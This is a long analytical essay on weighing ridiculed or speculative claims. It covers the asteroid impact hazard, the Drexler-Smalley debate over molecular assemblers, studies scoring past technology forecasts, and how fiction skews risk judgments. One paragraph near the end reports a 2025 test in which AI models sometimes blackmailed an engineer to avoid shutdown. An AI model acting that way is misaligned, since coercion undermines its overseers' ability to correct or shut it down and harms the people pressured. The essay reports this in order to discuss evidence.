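Some asteroids cross the Earth's orbit, and sooner or later one will hit the Earth. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, puts the energy of an impact by an asteroid a kilometer wide at about 30,000 megatons of TNT and expects an object at least that large about once every 100,000 years. Energy increases with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid 1.5 kilometers wide would release about 100,000 megatons. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro gave this as the rough threshold for a global catastrophe that would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people.

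Astronomers found the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's orbit in 1932, and Fletcher Watson of Harvard was writing about the danger of impacts by 1941. Few people paid attention, partly because many geologists still thought the Earth's large craters were volcanic. In the 1960s the geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others showed that impacts had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona and several other craters. Spaceflight, another idea that people had recently treated as a joke, then supplied much of the evidence for the danger. The Apollo astronauts brought back Moon rocks that scientists could date. By counting the craters on surfaces of known age, the scientists could calculate how often objects hit the Moon, and so the Earth.

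In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. At Gubbio in Italy they had found a thin layer from the time of the extinction that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. Many paleontologists resisted the idea, but in 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater in Mexico as the likely impact site.

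People could accept all this and still laugh at the idea of a present danger. Chapman, who had worked on the problem since 1981, calls this "the giggle factor". Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's program on near-Earth objects, used the same phrase in an interview excerpted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). He remembered people laughing and asking when the last impact had been. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids, columnists made fun of him.

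The absence of a large asteroid impact from recorded history is little reason to doubt the danger. If a large asteroid arrives once every 100,000 years on average, the chance of getting through 5,000 years of recorded history without one is about 95%. If the danger were imaginary, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95, close to the value of 1 that would mean the record was no evidence either way. Scientists had to estimate the rate from craters and telescope observations instead.

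Scientists could be dismissive too. In 1988 Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison submitted a summary of the modern danger from impacts to a conference on mass extinctions. The organizers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs, but eventually allowed a poster. The two later sent a full paper to *Science*, whose editors declined it without review. Chapman says he never properly learned why. *Nature* published the paper in 1994.

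Some of the suspicion had a basis. Edward Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were prominent at a 1992 Los Alamos workshop on how to stop an asteroid. Wood had written an analysis that exaggerated the danger from very small asteroids, which burn up harmlessly in the air. Other participants proposed using antimatter, an idea Chapman thought better suited to science fiction novels. The organizers kept journalists out, and the press wondered whether weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy now that the Cold War was over. Doubts about their motives were a good reason to check their numbers. Chapman, who had no connection with the weapons program, did so, and he asked the organizers to leave his name off the report. The flaws he found concerned small asteroids and did not affect the estimates for large ones.

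### Spaceguard and the comet that hit Jupiter

Congress asked NASA how to find dangerous asteroids faster, and a committee under Morrison responded in 1992 with NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*. The committee openly borrowed the name from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which people set up a similar project after an asteroid strikes Italy. The report proposed six telescopes, costing $50 million plus about $10 million a year. According to Chapman, they would have found about three quarters of the dangerous objects in 25 years.

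That comes to about $300 million. Chapman puts the average toll from impacts at hundreds of deaths a year, although a billion deaths every 300,000 years would average about 3,300. At only 300 a year, the expected toll over 25 years is 7,500, and three quarters of that is about 5,600. If finding an asteroid always allowed people to stop it, the survey would cost around $53,000 for each expected death it prevented. This excludes the cost of deflection, which would arise only if the survey found a dangerous asteroid. Sagan and Ostro also thought the search was well worth its cost, but Sagan worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

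NASA printed few copies of the report and did not build the network. The agency's head of solar system exploration saw the subject as competition for the research he preferred. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that ten years earlier the work had received very little recognition or support outside the committee he was addressing.

In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. Chapman thinks this finally made the danger seem real to the public, and Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the last fragments had struck. Yet the collision added little to what scientists knew about the risk to the Earth. Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth, and Chapman thinks the estimates for the Earth were already sound by 1990. The public had been too reassured by never having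 seen an impact, so its alarm at seeing one on another planet happened to bring its view of the risk closer to the truth.

Even then, progress was slow. NASA's next plan went to Congress in 1995 with a recommendation not to start it because of the budget. In March 1998 astronomers mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning the next day. New hearings followed, just before two films about impacts opened. By then NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometer within ten years.

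It has since passed that mark, though later than planned. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids of that size and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so astronomers have found roughly 95%. They have also found 11,373 asteroids wider than 140 meters, which could devastate a region, but about 14,000 are still missing. That puts the search at 45%, when Congress had wanted 90% by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that a single full-time civil servant was overseeing the agency's planetary defense office. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find most of the rest, had been delayed from 2026 to 2028, and NASA was still assembling it in October (NASA, 2026).

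Asteroid deflection was once only theoretical but has now succeeded in one test. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that the European spacecraft Hera reached the pair in November and found a crater the size of a stadium across one flattened face.

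A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by two centimeters a second moves it about 6,300 kilometers in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth, even before allowing for the way orbits magnify the change. With a few weeks' notice, the same push would move it too little to prevent an impact, and The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no means of deflection was ready for use. The part of the claim that people laughed at, that the danger is real, has therefore held up best. How well anyone could respond still depends on how early astronomers detect the asteroid.

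### Assemblers and gray goo

Drexler's assemblers would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. An assembler that could make almost anything could also make another assembler, and Drexler saw danger in this as well as promise. In *Engines of Creation* he imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become more than 68 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of materials first. He called the possibility that such machines would consume the living world the "gray goo problem".

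The arithmetic is correct, but bacteria also double quickly and have not come to outweigh the Earth. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone can build such a machine, or whether it could find the energy and materials to keep doubling outside a laboratory.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the first assumption in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, and that its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. He said they would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. Smalley and Drexler debated the issue in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* for Chemical & Engineering News.

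Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that build proteins) bring molecules together without gripping each atom, and that an assembler could do the same. "These fingers solve no problems and thus appear in no proposals," he wrote. He was right on this point, and Smalley in effect moved on to a better argument.

Smalley's second argument was a dilemma. If the assembler uses something like an enzyme, it needs water, and an enzyme in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology. If it works without water, it needs a kind of chemistry that nobody knows. Drexler chose the dry option, with conveyors and mechanical arms that bring molecules together in a vacuum. The arms prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until they are in position. He expected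 the process to be as reliable as switching in a computer if the molecules were suitably chosen.

In his last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said that it would usually produce the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. This is a question of fact, and the answer depends on how reliable each step must be. If building a part takes a million steps and each step fails once in a million times, only about 37% of the parts will be perfect. If each step fails once in a billion times, 99.9% will be. Drexler had calculations to support such reliability but no working device.

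Both men also used weaker arguments. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed the idea was impossible. Drexler compared his studies to calculations made before Sputnik and the Manhattan Project, two successes picked from a long list of proposals. He also quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, which is a version of Clarke's law and has no better support.

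Smalley ended by writing about schoolchildren who had told him they were afraid of self-replicating robots. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised that there would be "no such monster". Baum reports that Smalley also worried that talk of danger would weaken public support for nanotechnology. Smalley therefore had a motive to call assemblers impossible, and Drexler, given his life's work, had one to call them feasible.

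By then Drexler had moved away from free-roaming assemblers. His letters describe desktop factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots" and with parts that would be useless outside the factory. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need to build a machine that could replicate out of control, and that such a machine was very unlikely to arise by accident. They worried more about people deliberately using the technology to make weapons. Gray goo became a much weaker forecast because Drexler had found a better design, and Smalley's chemical objections had little to do with it.

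In 2006 the US National Research Council provided something close to the independent review Drexler had asked for. Its verdict was more accurate than either man's. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such a system, and it called for experiments.

Since then chemists have built many molecular machines, and three of these chemists won the Nobel Prize in 2016. One machine from a British laboratory joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but took hours to form each link. Researchers have also used microscope tips to move single atoms, including by mechanical contact alone, which supports Drexler on the basic principle. As of December 2026, however, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a desktop factory. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was far too early when he predicted, in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular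 assembly* (2003), that molecular assembly would be helping to end poverty and overcome disease by the 2020s.

### Could anyone have told them apart?

The tone of the dismissals would not have helped anyone judge the claims. The Times treated Goddard as someone who had missed a high school lesson, and Smalley told Drexler that he lived in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". Goddard was right, but Drexler has yet to produce his machine. The laziest ridicule was of asteroid impacts, the claim with the best evidence. Being laughed at didn't count in a claim's favor either. Parker (1950) warned readers of The Spectator not to ridicule space travel, because people had once scorned flying. Sagan later answered this kind of argument by pointing out that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

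A criticism is more useful if the critic specifies which part of a claim he denies. Woolley complained about money and did not dispute the physics, so anyone who read past "utter bilge" could see that his complaint gave no reason to think a rocket would fail.

The technical arguments would have told a contemporary much more. A reader who knew Newton's laws could have quickly dismissed the Times's objection. Those who laughed about asteroids offered no rival estimate of how often they hit. Smalley's first objection failed as badly as the Times's, but his second did not, and a reader who only counted the critics' mistakes would have been misled. The New Atlantis, for example, noted after the debate that nobody had managed to "sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology". Refuting a bad objection removed one reason to doubt that version, but there was still no experiment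 showing that it worked.

Readers could have judged these claims better by looking for the least-tested step in each mechanism. Goddard had already fired charges in a near vacuum and measured the speed of their exhaust. Astronomers had photographed asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and geologists had visited impact craters. Drexler's assemblers needed a large set of reliable reactions, none of which anyone had demonstrated in the form he required. On that evidence, a careful reader in 2003 could have found the claim about assemblers much less credible than the other two without calling assemblers impossible.

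That reader still could not have said when spaceflight would happen. Sputnik launched fifty-four years after Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation, and *Engines of Creation* is only forty years old.

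## How often speculative predictions have come true

Goddard, the asteroid hunters and Drexler are remembered because their cases were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often strange predictions succeed. To measure that, someone has to choose a list of predictions without regard to how they turned out, then grade every one. Several people have done this, and the success rates they report range from 3% to 89%, largely because they disagree about what to count.

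### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of eight experts grade the whole list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

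*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the five grades the judges could give. "Bingo" meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay" meant a good prediction that had come true. "Not Yet" meant that the prediction might still come true, "Oops" that it was just wrong, and "What?" that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45% met that standard. The judges gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and their worst to human hibernation lasting months or years.

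About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. The economist John Kay, discussing the same list in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), argued that someone who had projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. Forecasters can also correctly predict what will be technically feasible but misjudge what people will use. Kay noted, for example, that automated grocery stores had become feasible but that people didn't want them.

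Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's low figure and graded the hundred forecasts himself. He found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close, for a total of 74% if the close ones count.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, though this might mean only that they thought most of them plausible. Muehlhauser finds clearer evidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so they must have given the hundred "very likely" innovations an even higher chance. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He is less sure that 45% is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to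 judge the same list.

### Three science-fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when forecasting isn't their profession. He was then one of the heads of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He chose to study Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he paid the consultancy Arb Research to find and grade their predictions.

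Arb searched 475 files containing about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It did not use their stories, so the results don't show how often ideas from fiction come true. Most predictions had no date, and Arb usually gave those the average time span of the same author's dated ones. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's success rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and the last column gives the rates if those count as failures.

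| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the unclear cases | Success rate if they count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's successes are impressive and Heinlein's are mostly obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

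Arb's scorers tried to allow for obviousness by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). A rating of 4 or 5 is the closest measure in any of these studies to sounding like science fiction, though the two are not the same, and it allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. Across the three writers, the scorers gave a 4 or 5 to 25 of the 171 correct predictions (14.6%) and 37 of the 218 incorrect ones (17.0%). The likelihood ratio is 14.6/17.0, or about 0.86. Learning that one of these predictions was rated 4 or 5 would lower its chance of being right from 44% to 40%.

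That is close to the invented ratio of 0.89 in the earlier example about radical technology, but the agreement is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on Heinlein, who got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right. Without him the ratio rises to about 1.3, and difficulty counts slightly in a prediction's favor. The scorers also knew how everything had turned out, which may have made the correct predictions look easier than they were. The estimate is weak, but it doesn't suggest that boldness alone is strong evidence against a prediction about technology.

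### Why Kurzweil scores both 7% and 86%

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*. Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions exactly as written. The business forecaster Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, though Luu stopped partway through Kaku's book. Luu could not grade several others because their predictions were too vague or too few had come due.

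Kurzweil's admirers often say he is right 86% of the time. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, off by only a year or two. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and accepted 4 of the 59 predictions that seemed clear enough to judge, or about 7%. Counting the 12 near misses explains little of the difference, because Diamandis's figure would still be 78% without them.

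Kurzweil's and Luu's grades of Kurzweil's predictions differ mostly because the two men interpret the wording differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 both neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a kind of simulated evolution) would be in wide use. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms weren't, so Luu marked the whole prediction wrong. This way of grading is hard on detailed forecasts. If a prediction has three independent parts and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 22%. Generous grading has the opposite problem, since almost any prediction resembles something that happened and could be counted as correct.

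Luu also refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. Arb had marked at least one of these as correct, a remark by one of the three writers that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Luu is right that this isn't a prediction. The gap between Luu's figures and Arb's is also partly due to the choice of forecasters. Kurzweil expected technological progress to keep accelerating in nearly every field, while Clarke made many of his correct predictions by expecting unexciting progress.

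Luu and Karnofsky disagree about how to combine other people's grades of Kurzweil's predictions, but the predictions did badly by either method. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong reported how volunteers had graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale. Of all the individual votes, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objects to adding up the votes this way because volunteers could skip any prediction they liked, so some predictions received more votes than others. Luu instead averages the votes on each prediction, which leaves only 3 of the 105 close enough to "true" to count. But averaging moves grades toward the middle of the scale. If four people vote "true" and one votes "false", the average is only "weakly true". The same effect reduces the share graded "false" from 52% to about 30%.

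A high success rate can also come from choosing easy questions. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild predictions. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain left on January 31, 2020, so he won by a month.

Luu thinks the best forecasters are people with deep knowledge of their subject, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got half of his nine predictions right as written, and seven or eight if the general direction is enough. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record, and acknowledges the possible bias. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by many Americans and found that accuracy was unrelated to expertise in the particular subject and at most weakly related to general technical expertise.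 This is better evidence because Wise was not comparing a few people he already knew to be successful. Knowledge may still be useful for checking a mechanism, which is a different task from predicting the next fifty years.

### Right idea, wrong date

Forecasts of military technology have the highest scores. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists each graded the forecasts on subjects they knew. A forecast counted as entirely correct if someone, anywhere in the world, had fully tested such a system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit.

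The average score was 76%. If a forecast counts as a success when it was at least half right, 81% succeeded. The success rate rises to 89% if a forecast only had to point toward a field that had advanced and was still attracting research money. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 87%, while those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 65%, a pattern similar to the one Albright found.

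Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39% for shorter periods. The two studies used very different tests. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. If someone predicted in 1996 that a device would exist in 2020, the margin would be about seven years, so the device would have to arrive between 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would call the forecast right, but Fye and colleagues would call it wrong.

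The military list was also easier in some ways. Kott and Perconti removed statements that were too vague to assess, and a laser-guided tank shell is a more modest idea than human hibernation. The list even contains near opposites, since one author predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have laser weapons, while two others predicted that an aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another aircraft. But Kott and Perconti also rewrote forecasts that something was possible "if sufficient progress is made" as flat statements that it would exist. Nordmann complained about writers who drop the "if" in this way, and dropping it here probably made the forecasters look less accurate.

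In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders distinguish mistakes about whether a technology is possible from mistakes about when it will arrive. They name flight and spaceflight as technologies that experts wrongly called impossible, and list others that experts wrongly called imminent, including flying cars, moon bases, commercial hydrogen cars and cures for cancer. They compare invention to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. Calling the forest impassable requires knowing that every path is blocked, including those nobody has found, while promising to cross by a certain date requires knowing that at least one path is clear all the way. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show which mistake is more common.

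Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also list 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023. They graded 27 as too optimistic and left the other four open. Those 27 score 0% if they are judged by their dates, but 100% if they only had to be right that such cars were possible, because Waymo now runs a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities. Neither figure is a useful base rate, because they chose the forecasts to illustrate excessive optimism, and seven of the 27 came from Tesla's chief executive.

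Clarke collected examples of predictions that were too cautious, but his own were often too optimistic. He published a table of future inventions, warning readers not to take it too seriously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared the table with the world of 2020. Ten of the inventions had not arrived, including fusion power and weather control. Four arguably had, though two of those were far behind schedule. The success rate was 29% if late arrivals count and 14% if they don't.

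| Predictions | How someone chose them | What counted as right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for 2000 | The forecasters' own list | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, 389 clear cases | Search of about a third of their nonfiction | Scorers' judgment, often without a stated date | 44% |
| Kurzweil, 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | Wikipedia's list | Every part true as written | 7% |
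| Military technology, 81 forecasts for 2020 | Five works of the 1990s | A working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead | Dated forecasts | Arrival near the predicted year | 14% |

### Which rate to use for a new claim

These studies suggest different base rates for different kinds of prediction. Somewhat less than half of serious predictions about technology several decades ahead come true, when graders are fairly generous about details. Kahn and Wiener's list and the three writers' predictions fit this pattern. So do Wise's results, in which less than half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 had come true or were on the way to doing so. For a claim that something will happen around a particular year more than a decade away, 14% is a better starting point. Claims about computing or communication deserve a higher figure than claims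 about vehicles or medicine. A detailed picture of a transformed society, taken as a whole, deserves less than 10%.

Whether it makes sense to doubt every radical claim depends partly on these rates. In the earlier example, an outsider who judged claims individually and was right 70% of the time made 30 mistakes in every 100. If 45% of claims come true, someone who doubts all of them makes 45 mistakes, so even 70% accuracy is better than blanket doubt. If only 7% come true, the same person makes 7 mistakes, and blanket doubt is much better. An outsider should therefore be much more willing to doubt Kurzweil's whole vision of 2019 than the claim that a particular machine will exist someday.

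None of the studies selected predictions because they sounded like science fiction. Their lists mix bold ideas with dull ones, so the success rate for truly strange claims could be lower. The scorers also graded mostly what people said would happen. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee, and those failures are the mistakes Clarke complained about.

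Wise's study helps a little with the second gap. He found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change. Most predictions of change failed, but a specific forecast can fail even when the world does change. For example, someone in 1900 could have correctly doubted a particular design for a flying machine but wrongly concluded that people would keep traveling only by land and sea.

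### Why warnings of catastrophe have no score

None of these rates applies directly to a warning that a technology will cause a disaster. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Luu looked briefly at a few well-known pessimists and thought they had done no better than the optimists. The clearest example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

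Some warnings may have failed because they prompted people to prevent the disaster, and a scorer who marks these wrong counts successful prevention as bad forecasting. People often defend failed warnings this way, but Ehrlich can't, because he said the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Predictions of human extinction are even harder to score. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so every such prediction whose date has passed is a failure, even if the danger was real.

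People who issue serious warnings also often claim only a small chance of disaster, and it takes a very long record to test such claims. Suppose people issue 20 unrelated warnings and none of the disasters happens. The probability of that outcome is about 36% if each disaster had a 5% chance and about 90% if each had a 0.5% chance. The record therefore favors the lower figure by a factor of only 2.5, even though the two figures differ by a factor of ten.

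A warning also depends on predicting how a technology will affect people, and Wise found that forecasters were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. This is a reason to doubt any particular story of disaster, and equally to doubt assurances that a new technology will be harmless. Asteroid impacts avoid most of these problems because we can estimate how often they happen from craters, without relying on forecasts. We have no such record for a danger from a technology that nobody has built, so we have to estimate its probability by examining how it would cause harm.

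## Whether an origin in fiction counts against a claim

Novelists have often described the possible harms of a new technology before anyone examined them, and critics often treat this as a reason to doubt that the harms could occur. According to the summary of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), tales of AI that wants to survive and manipulates people "say more about us than they do about language models." That may be right about why people tell the tales, but it does not settle what language models will do.

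### The genetic fallacy and its limit

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream was a very poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists had better reasons from experiments. When they replaced one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with something else, they always got a single compound, and when they replaced two, they got three different compounds. These are the numbers expected from a ring of six equal positions.

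An origin in fiction does matter when it is the only reason for believing a claim. A clock stopped at three shows three whatever the time is, so its reading is no evidence either way. Suppose a person gives a claim a 5% chance, then raises it to 30% after seeing a film about it. If the screenwriter would have told the same story whether or not the claim was true, the person should go back to 5%. They shouldn't drop to zero, because the original 5% didn't depend on the film.

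The same story can contain both claims based on evidence and guesses. In *The World Set Free*, the claim about the energy inside atoms was based on measurements of radium, while the date of 1933 was a guess. A careful reader could have given weight to the claim about energy and none to the date, though both came from a novel.

An origin in fiction would count against a claim only if novelists preferred things that never happen. They may well do so, since a faster-than-light ship is more useful to a plot than a slightly better pump. But the ship is also a much more radical claim, so a fair test would compare equally bold claims from novelists and engineers. The studies of past forecasts used hardly any fiction.

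### Why extra detail sounds convincing

A story can also distort the judgment of people who know it is only a story. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

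That can't be right, because relations end in every case where both things happen:

chance of both = chance of a suspension × chance of an invasion if there is a suspension

The last factor can't exceed 1, so adding the invasion can't raise the probability. But the forecasters gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the suspension alone. An invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, and they seem to have judged how well the events fit together instead of how likely they were.

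Different people answered the two questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. Those asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was too low. A scenario can be useful by reminding people of a route they had overlooked, and the right response is then to raise the estimate for the suspension as well. But forgetting Poland can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman found that both experts and laypeople made the same error when each person judged both versions.

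Fiction consists largely of such details. As with Kurzweil's many-part predictions, each one lowers the chance that the whole is right, even though every step may seem reasonable to the reader. That apparent reasonableness may be one reason the narrative devices López found in writing about nanotechnology are persuasive. The same rule also means that a critic who refutes a plot has not ruled out its outcome. Showing in 1982 that the Soviet Union would not invade Poland, for example, would have ruled out only one route to a suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

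### Dull dangers and dramatic ones

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a related problem "good-story bias." People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so futures that make good stories seem familiar and therefore realistic. Many films show heroes fighting off monsters or robots, but hardly any show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and nobody left to take its place, because that would be dull to watch. Bostrom thought the dull ending might be much more probable. He suggested raising the probability estimates for boring disasters and lowering those for dramatic ones, which could increase the estimate of total risk.

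His argument is plausible, but he did not measure the bias, so his argument doesn't show how large a correction to make. It is also awkward for people who worry about AI, because a war between humans and robots is just the kind of danger he thought people would overestimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the same problem in a 2007 essay on generalizing from fictional evidence. He complained that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. Few of them think the films are accurate, but they start from the film and usually adjust too little. Even someone who argues that AI will be nothing like *The Terminator* has still taken the question from the film. A screenwriter also has to decide how everything turns out, while an honest forecaster would often have to say "maybe".

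The films can therefore mislead people in either direction. One viewer may come to expect an army of robots, while another may find the army ridiculous and dismiss every danger from AI. Both viewers give too little attention to dangers that nobody would film, such as the warming Callendar reported, which was a few thousandths of a degree a year and had no villain.

Researchers sometimes choose vivid examples on purpose. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that, in a fictional test, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", in particular policymakers (quoted in Willison 2026). The models did behave this way, so the test is better evidence than a film. But the researchers built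 the scene to be memorable, and its vividness doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

Some people reason from fiction without making a forecast. Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, argues that ethicists should use stories about future technology to examine values, not to defend policies. His main example is a short story by Eileen Gunn about Margaret, an office worker who buys genetic changes that give her insect traits, hoping to reach middle management. The changes work, and she bites off her boss's head. Stoner thinks she has made a mistake, because her ambitions don't suit her and the changes will stop her from outgrowing them. He concludes that radical enhancement would probably be a mistake for his readers too.

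However, Gunn decided how Margaret's life would go, and another author could have written about a happy insect. To extend the point from Margaret to everyone else, Stoner cites psychological research that found people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. That research is evidence about real people, and the story helps readers see why it might matter.

### Stories that inventors copy

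Fiction can also influence what people build, and this makes its predictions look better than they were. In a 2010 paper, the scholar David Kirby introduced the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that works on screen before it exists (the diegesis is the world inside the story). He argued that a film can persuade a large audience that a device is needed, practical and beneficial. The filmmakers control everything about the device, so it breaks down only if the plot requires it.

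In *Minority Report* (2002), the hero operates a computer by waving his gloved hands. John Underkoffler, who designed this interface for the film, had already studied similar ones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he later helped found a company to build them. The film publicized research that was already under way rather than predicting his product.

Wells's influence on Winston Churchill is harder to establish. In a 1924 article, "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Churchill asked whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might have the force of a thousand tons of explosive and destroy a town at a stroke. Ahmed (2015), in *Was H G Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?*, reports that Graham Farmelo, who wrote a book on Churchill and the bomb, traces this image directly to *The World Set Free*. Churchill said he had read all of Wells's novels twice, so the influence is likely.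 But Wells's bombs were two feet across and went on exploding for weeks, and Churchill had also asked the physicist Frederick Lindemann to discuss the subject with him.

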